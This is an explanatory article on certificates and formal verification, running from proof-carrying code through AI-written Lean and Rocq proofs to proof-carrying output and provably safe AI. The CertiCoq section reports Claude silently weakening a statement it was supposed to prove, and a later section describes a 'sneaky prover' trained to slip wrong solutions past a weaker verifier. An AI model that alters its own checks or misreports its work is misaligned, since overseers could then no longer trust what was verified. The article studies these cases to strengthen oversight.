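Certificates are short for many everyday computations, but can become very long for proofs that a hard search has no better answer:

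| Result | Certificate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 | −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6, so every common divisor must divide 6 | Two numbers |
| A word doesn't occur in a text | One mismatched letter for each position where the word could start | Grows with the text |
| A plan is the best for a linear program | Dual values | One number per limit |
| A list of yes-or-no conditions has no solution | Proof log | Can grow exponentially |
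| A round trip is the shortest | A division into cases, with a lower bound for each | Can grow exponentially |

For the last two, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the producer questions, can get around this limit in principle. Certificates can also be hard to find for fast randomized algorithms that sometimes err. If their answers had certificates that a program could check just as fast without randomness, rerunning the algorithm until a certificate passed would give a method that is just as fast on average and never wrong. For some problems, nobody knows such a method.

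McConnell and colleagues prove that almost any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers without becoming much slower. But the certificate then includes a formal proof that the program is correct, and someone has to write that proof first.

When proving that an answer is the best would take too long, a partial certificate can still limit how far it is from the best. Suppose the company must pay each invoice in full or not at all, and the agent finds a plan that saves $980. The dual values from the simpler problem, which allows partial payments, prove that no plan can save more than $1,000. The manager knows that a better plan could save at most another $20, and can decide whether to look for one.

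## Proof-carrying code and proofs written by AI

Dual values certify a single payment plan, while a formal proof about the payment-scheduling program covers every run in advance. But for decades, writing such a proof took experts much longer than writing the program.

### Code that arrives with its proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) shows how a computer can safely run code from an unknown source. Its main example is the packet filter, a small routine that an application gives to the operating system. The operating system runs the filter on every packet that arrives from the network to decide whether to pass it to the application. For speed, the filter runs inside the operating system, where one write to the wrong memory address could corrupt the whole machine.

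The usual protection was to interpret the filter one instruction at a time and stop it if it tried something forbidden, which made it about ten times slower. *Proof-carrying code* moves all the checking to before the first run:

1. The host (here the operating system) publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and may write only to the scratch memory. It may jump only forward, which guarantees that it finishes, and it must leave certain registers (storage slots in the processor) alone. The policy also lists what the host promises in return, for example that every packet is at least 64 bytes long.
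2. The producer writes the filter in machine code, works out the conditions it must meet to obey the policy, and proves that the host's promises guarantee them.
3. The producer sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host works out the conditions again from the code it received, using a fixed rule for each type of instruction.
5. The host checks that the proof establishes exactly these conditions. If it does, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

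Necula and Lee explain the fourth step with an even smaller program. Suppose the operating system keeps a table in which each application has an entry with two parts, a tag and some data. The application may always read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't 0. It submits code that adds 1 to the data whenever the tag allows this. The host derives a condition for each instruction that touches memory:

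| Instruction | Condition | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add 8 to the address of the tag, which gives the address of the data | None | |
| 2. Read the data | The data is readable | The host promises it |
| 3. Subtract 8 from the address of the data, and read the tag there | The tag is readable | The host promises it |
| 4. Add 1 to the copy of the data | None | |
| 5. If the tag is 0, skip the next instruction | None | |
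| 6. Write the new value back | If the tag isn't 0, the data is writable | The host promises it |

The host works backward from the end. Instruction 6 requires the data to be writable, and instruction 5 limits that requirement to cases where the tag isn't 0. Without instruction 5, the producer would have to prove that the data is writable whatever the tag is. The host doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof could exist.

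The proof must cover even obvious steps. Instruction 3 finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8, and the proof has to show that this gives the original address. Numbers in a processor wrap around when they get too large, so this holds only if the original address was a valid register value, which the host also guarantees. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

### Why the host doesn't have to trust the producer

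The host itself derives the conditions that the proof must establish, so its decision doesn't depend on what the producer says about the code. If an attacker changes the code on its way to the host, the conditions almost always change too, and the proof no longer matches them. If the attacker changes the proof, it becomes invalid. If the attacker changes both and the host still accepts them, the new program also obeys the policy, so the host can run it safely.

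A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, because it only identifies the sender. An honest programmer can sign an unsafe program by mistake.

The host still has to rely on its policy, its rules for deriving conditions, its proof checker and the processor. The checker was about five pages of C, and Necula and Lee point out that anyone who distrusts it can write their own.

They tested the scheme on four packet filters:

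| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The TCP filter was faster than an interpreted filter, and the time it saved made up for the time spent on checking after 1,200 packets, about a second of traffic on the measured network.

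These proofs cover only safety. A filter that throws away every packet the application needs would pass, because the policy doesn't specify which packets the filter should accept.

Finding the proofs was a bigger obstacle. Necula and Lee's software needed only 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a packet filter, once they had given it enough facts about arithmetic, but packet filters contain no loops. Proving something about a loop usually requires a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "the reading position is never past the end of the packet". When Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, they had to write the invariant by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

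### A function, a specification and a proof

Programmers now usually write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean or Rocq in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs formally. Its *kernel* is the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. (This has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) Here is a complete example in Lean:

```lean
def pay (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
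  if amount ≤ balance then amount else 0

theorem never_overspends (balance amount : Nat) :
    pay balance amount ≤ balance := by
  unfold pay
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.zero_le balance
```

The first two lines are the program. It takes an account balance and an invoice amount, pays the invoice if the balance covers it, and otherwise pays 0. The next two lines are the specification, which requires the payment to be at most the balance for every balance and amount.

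The rest is the proof. `unfold pay` replaces the program's name with its definition, and `split` separates the two cases. In the first case, the program has tested that the amount is at most the balance. That is the fact to be proved, so `assumption` cites it. In the second case, the program pays 0, and the last line cites the rule that 0 is never greater than a whole number.

These four lines cover every pair of numbers. If the agent had written `amount ≤ balance + 100` in the program, the first case would fail, because an amount can pass that check and still exceed the balance. No other proof would work either, because the theorem would be false. For example, the program would pay a $100 invoice from an empty account.

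Words like `split` are instructions to software that builds a much more detailed proof, and the kernel checks only the detailed version. A bug in that software can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and its proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is an elaborate version of checking that an amount field contains a number. Necula and Lee's checker also checked proofs by checking types.

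The manager can skip the program and the proof but has to read the specification carefully, because a program that always pays 0 also satisfies it. To rule this out, the manager would need a second theorem, that the program pays the full amount whenever the balance covers it. `Nat` means a whole number from 0 upward, so neither theorem would apply to an overdrawn account.

### A compiler proof written with Claude

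Early AI tools could prove only a minority of the theorems that real verification projects need. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) cites two results from 2025: Qin and colleagues' models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system, and Thompson and colleagues' tool proved 32% of theorems from open-source Rocq projects. These were separate theorems, and Paraskevopoulou wanted to know whether a model could write one long, connected proof.

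The proof concerns CertiCoq, a compiler that translates programs from Rocq's language into C or WebAssembly. A bug in a compiler can break a correct program, so CertiCoq's developers prove its stages correct one by one. One stage names every intermediate result. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". The theorem is that the rewritten program gives a matching result whenever the original finishes.

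Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a similar stage. Paraskevopoulou first told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete an abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines, but it got stuck trying similar things. For the second attempt, Claude started over and used the human proof as a template. It laid out the cases, left placeholders in the difficult ones, and then filled them in, sometimes working for hours without supervision. After about 96 hours it had a proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human one. Paraskevopoulou advised on strategy, answered questions about the reasoning in plain language, and corrected two commands by hand. Nobody recorded how many hours of human work this took.

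Claude did worst on what should have been the easiest of the four parts. It copied the entire human proof and tried to fix the errors one at a time, although the two stages differ in many details.

A more serious problem involved programs that never finish. The usual technique counts steps and requires the rewritten program to take at least as many as the original. But naming the results can save steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the rewriting and two after it. Claude found this counterexample and explained it in a comment, but to get around the problem, it also removed the bound on the number of steps from a statement it was supposed to prove, without reporting the change. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid for the weaker statement. The change was discovered during work on the top-level theorem.

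In Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, the host derives the statement to be proved, so the producer can't substitute a weaker one. In a proof assistant, the producer often writes both the statement and the proof, which removes this protection. An overseer can recover most of it by fixing the final theorem and its definitions before the work starts and having a script confirm that they haven't changed. If the producer then weakens an intermediate statement too much, the proof of the final theorem will fail.

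Paraskevopoulou concludes that people should carefully review proofs as well as statements. Reviewing the proofs seems unnecessary if the final theorem is fixed, because the kernel checks every step, and Rocq can list any placeholders or unproved assumptions the theorem still depends on. Reading 7,783 lines would also take much of the time the proof was meant to save.

Sometimes a program can write the specifications. In *lf-lean*, Theorem, a company that develops verification tools, had AI models translate 1,276 statements from the Rocq textbook *Logical Foundations* and prove that each translation was faithful. The models completed 97% on their own. People solved six very difficult ones in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people alone would have needed almost three years. Software was able to generate the specifications because a translation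 is correct if it matches the original, but most new programs have no original to match.

### From random tests to proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem found another source of specifications in tests that programmers had already written. A *fuzz test* runs software on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use. Each test has an entry point that accepts any string of bytes, so it implicitly specifies that no input should cause a crash.

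Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and went as follows:

1. The researchers expressed the expected outcome of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their own code).
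2. Claude wrote a proof of this property in Rocq.
3. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, while the proof covers all of them.

Like Necula and Lee, the researchers worked with machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But Necula and Lee's longest packet filter had 47 instructions. A typical program in the new project had about 18,000, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

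The search for proofs also exposed bugs, because a program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, which attackers can often exploit.

For some targets, Claude changed the code before it could prove anything. Users of an affected library get the guarantee only once they install the corrected version. For other targets, Claude found no proof, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

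The proofs are about a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs as a single thread and contains all the library code it needs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the researchers' caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard C library, glibc, when the program starts. So the proofs' guarantee applies only to a version of the software that few people use. The project still found real bugs because a bug in the source code would usually show up in both versions.

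A library that never crashes can still give wrong results. A decompression library, for example, could return the wrong file. In a few cases, the researchers also obtained proofs of correct behavior. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

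To check whether that description was right, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for about 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. Proving the interpreter correct against the formal description couldn't have revealed these differences, because the interpreter followed that description exactly.

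### Closer to the software people run

Leip works at Zellic, a security company that is trying to produce similar proofs for ordinary x86 computers. This is difficult because code for these machines is much more complicated. For example, glibc compares pieces of text before a program starts its own work. The version of the comparison routine that it uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent routine in the RISC-V project's simpler library has 14 and 4.

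The project began in mid-September 2026 and combined frontier models with human experts. By the end of October, it had produced a Lean proof covering everything one small x86 program does, from launch through input and output to exit. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

The theorem rests on many assumptions, including that the processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, although it restricts what the program may do before crashing. Someone who hears only that Zellic has "verified" the program would probably not guess these limits.

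### What the proofs cost

seL4, the best-known verified operating system kernel, shows how much work it takes people to write proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

AI-written proofs can be much longer. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives that total for the 123 libraries. Alperen Keles, a software researcher, put the total at a billion in a later blog post. Reading 180 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take more than five years. OpenNET's figure of about 600,000 lines per program works out to 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction. If a line of C compiles to five instructions, that is 165 lines of proof per line of C, about seven times the ratio for seL4.

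Such ratios are only a rough guide. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) criticizes a research paper for listing the ratios of six verified systems, from 20 to 1 for seL4 down to 5 to 1, as if they measured progress. A good method can make a proof short, but so can a simple program or a weak theorem. The seL4 proof covers what the system does, while most of Claude's proofs cover only crashes, so the ratios understate the difference in what a line of proof achieves.

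Length matters less if no person has to read the proof. The proof Claude wrote for Paraskevopoulou was 47% longer than the human one, partly because Claude wrote more verbosely, but the extra length doesn't make the theorem less certain. Longer proofs do take more computing time to write and check. Claude had to recompile the file to see whether a correction worked, which Paraskevopoulou describes as slow, and fixing one error often introduced another.

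Requiring a proof can also change how the program is written. Necula and Lee note that a producer who can't prove some code safe can insert extra run-time checks, which make the proof easier but slow the program. A producer who has to prove everything also has a reason to write simpler code, since a 14-instruction routine is much easier to reason about than a 316-instruction one. Simpler code may help an overseer, unless it is too slow to use.

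Verified code can still be fast. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran about 25% faster than versions with inserted checks, because a program proven never to break a rule doesn't need to check for violations as it runs. Their checksum routine was twice as fast as the operating system's own. Philipp's AI-written proof checkers are a more recent example.

Finding bugs early offsets some of the effort of writing proofs. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers of the Monad blockchain started proving properties of a new feature when it existed only as a design document. Within a few weeks, they found a mistake in the design while trying to prove that accounts could cover their fees. Fixing a mistake at that stage means editing a document rather than changing running software. The proof covered only a model of the feature, so the developers later proved that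 the C++ function matched the model.

### Should proofs replace human reviewers?

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. With such a proof, he would prefer AI-generated code to handwritten code, which has bugs of its own. He considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects hallucinated proofs and the model has to try again.

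He made this argument as a prediction in December 2025, and the results of 2026 support much of it. Claude produced 180 million lines of proof, more than any person could have reviewed, and a checker small enough for experts to examine accepted them. A failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't mislead anyone.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream and is optimistic about it. But he doesn't feel much confidence when he hears that someone has verified a system, because verified systems still have bugs and people use the word "verified" to mean very different things. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalize some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus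 call this good news but point out that finding bugs, even very effectively, doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe that writing specifications takes expertise.

A proof also covers only the software it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports a fuzz test of a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The test found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that executes Lean programs. The theorem about zlib was still true, but anyone running the program was exposed to the bug. Proofs about machine code avoid this gap because they include all the supporting code that ends up in the program. Leip argues that most of what must still be trusted is shared between programs, since the same proof checker and model of the processor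 serve for all of them and only the specification is new each time.

Kleppmann's proposal therefore works best for properties that people can state briefly and that apply to many programs, such as never crashing or never writing outside the permitted memory. A proof rules out violations of these properties, which human reviewers are bad at finding in long programs. Reviewers also judge whether a change is a good idea and whether it does what the customer wanted. A proof can't settle either question unless someone first turns it into a specification.

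In the accounts department, the agent could prove that its scheduling program never pays the same invoice number twice and never spends more than the balance. The manager, or a colleague who can read Lean, would approve those two statements once. If the company later starts paying in a second currency, the agent has to change the program, and the old proof no longer applies. The experts who verified seL4 had to do more proof work by hand after every such change. An AI system can write the new proof, and a script can confirm that the two statements are the ones the manager approved. In this case, though, the second statement has to cover two balances, so somebody has to read it again.

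## Certificates for decisions, numbers and prose

Much of what AI systems produce isn't a program. The agent in the accounts department may have to work out a tax deduction, decide whether to release a payment or write a paragraph of advice. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to such answers and calls the result *proof-carrying output*.

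### A published rule and a proof for each answer

The scheme has five steps:

1. An authority, such as a tax agency, publishes a rule φ about signed inputs *x* and an answer *y*. The rule must be *decidable*, meaning that a program can always determine whether it holds.
2. The AI system returns *y* with a machine-checkable proof that φ(*x*, *y*) is true.
3. The user runs an independent validator on the proof.
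4. Before acting, the user commits the question, rule, answer, proof, validator version and time to a log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. The user acts on the answer, and reveals the proof only in an audit.

Avni and colleagues implemented this for tax computation, self-driving cars and recommendations. The 2025 US cap on deductions for state and local taxes shows what a proof would have to establish. For most taxpayers, the cap is $40,000, but it falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, to a minimum of $10,000. Suppose a taxpayer earned $550,000 and paid $45,000 in state and local taxes. The cap is 40,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = $25,000, so φ is true only if *y* is $25,000. If the AI system omits the reduction and answers $40,000, no valid proof exists.

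The proof adds little here, because the validator could compute the deduction itself. A proof is more useful when evaluating the rule directly would take too long, for example when the answer must be the lowest tax that any permitted combination of choices would give.

Avni and colleagues exclude free prose, the truth of the inputs and the correctness of the rule from the scheme. If the taxpayer's signed statement gives an income of $480,000 when the true figure is $550,000, a proof that the deduction is $40,000 is still valid.

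### Turning tax law into a rule

Somebody also has to write φ. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report in *Law And Order* that Direct File, the US government's own tax filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years. They had AI models translate tax forms and their instructions into programs with one function for each box on a form, including one for the cap on state and local taxes. Their software runs the program on sample returns for which the correct value of every box is known. When a value is wrong, a model rewrites the function for that box, and the cycle repeats.

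They then tested the programs on separate returns written by accountants:

| Share of returns fully correct | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the return itself | 38% | 40% | Not tested |
| Same, with web search | 66% | 64% | Not tested |
| Model translates the forms into a program once | 95% | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| Model revises the program after test runs | 100% | 95% | 37.5% |
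| Model repairs the program box by box | 100% | 85% | 95% |

Judging by the percentages, the first two rows seem to cover 50 returns and the others 40, so the comparison is rough. But writing a program and testing it clearly worked better than asking a model for the answer. Repairing the program box by box greatly helped GPT-5.5 and made no difference to GPT-6, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with ordinary revision than with box-by-box repair.

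Han and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on a few dozen returns doesn't establish that the program matches the law for every taxpayer. Checking this by reading the program would be slow, because it has more than 10,000 lines of Lean. If a tax agency published the program as φ, it would be asking everyone to trust a specification far longer than most users of the proofs could review.

### Committing to an answer before acting on it

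The log in the fourth step prevents people from changing their account later. To make a commitment, the user typically adds a long random number to the record and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes. Only the hash goes into the log. In an audit, the user reveals the record and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

Avni and colleagues want the log to have four properties. *Binding* means that the user can't substitute a different record. *Hiding* means that the log doesn't reveal the record before the audit. This requires the random number, because without it an outsider could hash every plausible tax return and look for a match. *Temporal ordering* establishes that the commitment came before the action, and *audit correctness* means that the audit reaches the right verdict. Together, these properties prevent the taxpayer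 from later denying which answer and proof they relied on. A proof alone can't do this, since someone could have written it after the tax agency started asking questions.

The log can use the same technique. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each entry contains a commitment to earlier entries, so altering an old entry invalidates every entry after it.

A perfect log can still record bad decisions. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes signed records that can be checked to confirm where an output came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is safe or follows a policy. An agent might also act without making a log entry. *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats complete logging as its strongest deployment assumption, and bases it on a design in which only the component that carries out actions holds the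 necessary credentials. In the accounts department, a separate payment program, not the agent, would hold the bank password and log every transfer before making it.

### Checking a decision without seeing the data

The company may also need to convince its bank that a payment follows the rules without showing the bank its invoices. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes to do this by turning rules into polynomials, for which cryptographers already have short proofs. A result of 0 means that the rule holds, and any positive result means that it doesn't:

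| Rule | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| *a* equals *b* | (*a* − *b*)² |
| Both rules hold | Add their polynomials |
| At least one rule holds | Multiply their polynomials |

Suppose the payment *p* must equal the invoice amount *a*, and the bank account *b* must be one of the supplier's two registered accounts, *f* and *g*. The whole rule becomes

(p − a)² + (b − f)² × (b − g)².

If the agent pays $1,820 for invoice 17 instead of $1,280, the first term is 540² = 291,600, so the result can't be 0 whatever the account is. Because the terms are squared, errors can't cancel out as they can in a control total.

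The agent, or software working with it, then attaches a cryptographic proof that the result is 0. The bank can check this proof without redoing the calculation, and in some versions without learning the amounts. A false proof has a small chance of passing, as with Freivalds' test.

For longer calculations, the data behind the proof must include the intermediate steps. In Gabbay's example, a certificate that 2² = 4 fails the check unless it also contains 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, each linked to the step before it.

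### Certificates around a language model

Prose is harder to certify because no decidable rule determines whether a paragraph of medical advice is true. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore leaves the language model unverified and certifies the calculations around it in Lean. Its three main kinds of certificate cover evidence, document search and actions.

To check an answer against evidence, one AI model splits it into separate claims and gives each a weight. Another rates how strongly the retrieved documents support or contradict each claim. Ordinary code then labels each claim supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither). The system releases the answer only if enough of its weight is supported and little enough is contradicted or contested. Lean checks the labels, the sums and the release rule. In one illustration, documents support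 claims carrying 92% of the weight in a recommendation for a blood thinner, but a drug label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys can tolerate it. That claim's 8% weight exceeds the 5% limit, so the system blocks the answer, although a score that counted only support would have let it through.

The system can release the heaviest set of claims that satisfies all the rules, instead of withholding everything. In Koomullil's example, the answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The evidence contradicts the allergy check and doesn't settle the follow-up. A rule forbids recommending the drug without a successful allergy check. The system therefore releases only the diagnosis and the dose frequency, so the reader learns how often to take a drug that the answer no longer names. The certificate is still valid because no rule connects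 the dose frequency to the drug.

Search systems often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare embeddings to find relevant documents. The certificate for document search records how far a query's embedding moves under a fixed list of paraphrases. If it moves by at most 0.12, its similarity to any document changes by at most 0.12 (for embeddings of length 1). A document that scores 0.84 will then score at least 0.72 under all of those paraphrases, so it will stay in the results if the cutoff is 0.70.

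For actions, people write conditions that must hold before and after each step. An agent may delete a file, for example, only if the file belongs to the user, is in the permitted folder and is more than 30 days old. The model proposes the action, and a small program checks the conditions and decides whether to carry it out.

These certificates depend on assumptions that no mathematical proof can remove. Koomullil's Lean code lists five, so an overseer knows what to test. They include that the judge reads the evidence correctly, that the list of claims matches the answer, and that the paraphrases preserve the meaning. Koomullil recommends retesting the judge every month and whenever the documents or the judging model change. The action certificates need none of the five assumptions, but people can still write the wrong conditions.

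### What the pilots measured

Koomullil tested the evidence certificate on answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. The certificate blocked all 264 answers into which the researchers had inserted a contradiction, and 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A much simpler check, which looked only for contradictions, blocked 97.7% of the altered answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones. The full certificate therefore blocked six more altered answers and four more unaltered ones.

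The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-5 judged the evidence, and it was also one of three models that decided which altered answers were clear enough to include in the test. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. The false alarm rate depended heavily on how the judge read the passages, which Lean doesn't check. It rose from 6.4% to 35.0% when the judge read one passage at a time instead of all of them together, since some claims combine facts from several passages.

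The search certificate did badly on short questions. An edit that changes a text's meaning should move its embedding further than a paraphrase does. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every paraphrase for only 30% of 209 questions, but for all 64 longer passages. Even then, the certificate poorly predicted which paraphrases would change the search results.

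To test the action certificate, Koomullil planned to trick an agent into unsafe actions, but GPT-5 ignored the tricks more than 95% of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The certificate blocked 12 of them, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden patterns. Neither blocked any of six legitimate changes, such as deletions. The checker enforced its rules correctly, but the rules were too weak to stop the six unsafe actions that the certificate missed. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and one moved a recent file, which the rules allowed because they restricted only deleting such files.

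Checking a certificate usually takes less than a second, but producing one can be expensive because the system may need many extra calls to AI models. Koomullil's rough upper estimate, which the pilots didn't test, is 5 to 20 times the cost of an ordinary answer. This could be reasonable for a prescription or a large payment, but not for a casual question.

### Requiring safety proofs from powerful AI

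Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose going much further in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that people can safely control AI more capable than themselves only if it must prove that its actions are safe. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI systems rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. The hardware runs only this proven code. AI may write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

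Secure hardware would enforce similar rules, called *provable contracts*, on dangerous equipment. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and release a deadly virus, the design software wouldn't produce it without a proof that it was safe for humans. The data center's chips wouldn't run uncertified software, and neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones meant to spread the virus would start without a proof. The terrorists would have to defeat all of these barriers.

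Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. This is a good reason to want proofs, but failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the computer, which may omit something an attacker can use.

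In 2023 their plan also depended on AI becoming much better at writing proofs, and that has happened. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write formally verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries followed within a year. Methods for converting neural networks into verified code have improved more slowly, and the most capable AI systems are still neural networks. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract more of what the networks have learned as code, which would make the conversion easier over time.

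### Is there a good enough model of the world?

Later proposals, often called *guaranteed safe AI*, have three separate parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Critics object mainly to the first part, because nobody has an adequate formal model of the physical and social world. Proving that a new protein is safe for humans would require a model of how it behaves in every kind of human body, and a proof about an AI system that gives political advice would require a model of how people respond to it. Verifying a compression library requires no such model, because a processor's manual describes almost everything relevant.

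This matters because Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, but their list of unsolved problems includes limiting the errors in such models and building sensors that an attacker can't fool. They suggest comparing readings from several sensors, but this redundancy, like that of repeated AI answers, works only if the same attack doesn't fool them all.

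Proponents reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify the world as it is, and can start with properties that are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is the property that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Proving it would eliminate a large class of attacks, but it wouldn't stop a thief who persuades an employee to reveal a password, because the thief then has valid credentials.

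The reply is convincing for software and for simple limits on machines, such as a drone that can't take off without a signed permit. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a virus-design program could prove its products safe for humans. A DNA synthesizer could instead make only sequences on an approved list. That rule needs no model of the human body, but experts have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine would reject many harmless sequences.

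Von Hippel makes a more modest case in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. An AI system would work inside a restricted environment and have to prove, for example, that an app it wrote has no security holes. Von Hippel, who co-founded a company that turns informal requirements into formal ones, says this approach can't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because it covers only what people can prove or disprove. It also costs more than having no safety system, so companies need a reason to adopt it. Users of downloadable models would each have to choose to run the checks. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro would require the checks in all sufficiently powerful hardware worldwide.

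## Training models to write answers that a weaker checker can follow

No fixed program can check every step of an explanation written in ordinary language, such as a worked solution to a math problem. Some researchers have therefore trained models to write explanations that a much weaker model can check, hoping that people will find them easier to check too.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

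In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers, not for solutions that a weaker checker could follow. It became more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

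Kirchner and colleagues then used a *prover–verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues had introduced in 2021. The prover is the producer and the verifier is the checker, but this checker is a small language model that learns rather than a fixed program. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

The prover has two roles, and its prompt determines which one it plays. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round of training has three steps:

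1. The verifier practices on correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practices on a separate set of problems. Software compares its final answers with the known ones and computes its reward.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data carries over to the next round.

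For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Any solution that scores below the batch's average earns −1. A solution that scores 0.8 above the average earns the helpful prover 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The same solution earns the sneaky prover −0.8 if it is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong.

The sneaky prover's mistakes were obvious at first but became subtler. In one later example, two roommates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each roommate owes $100 instead of $75.

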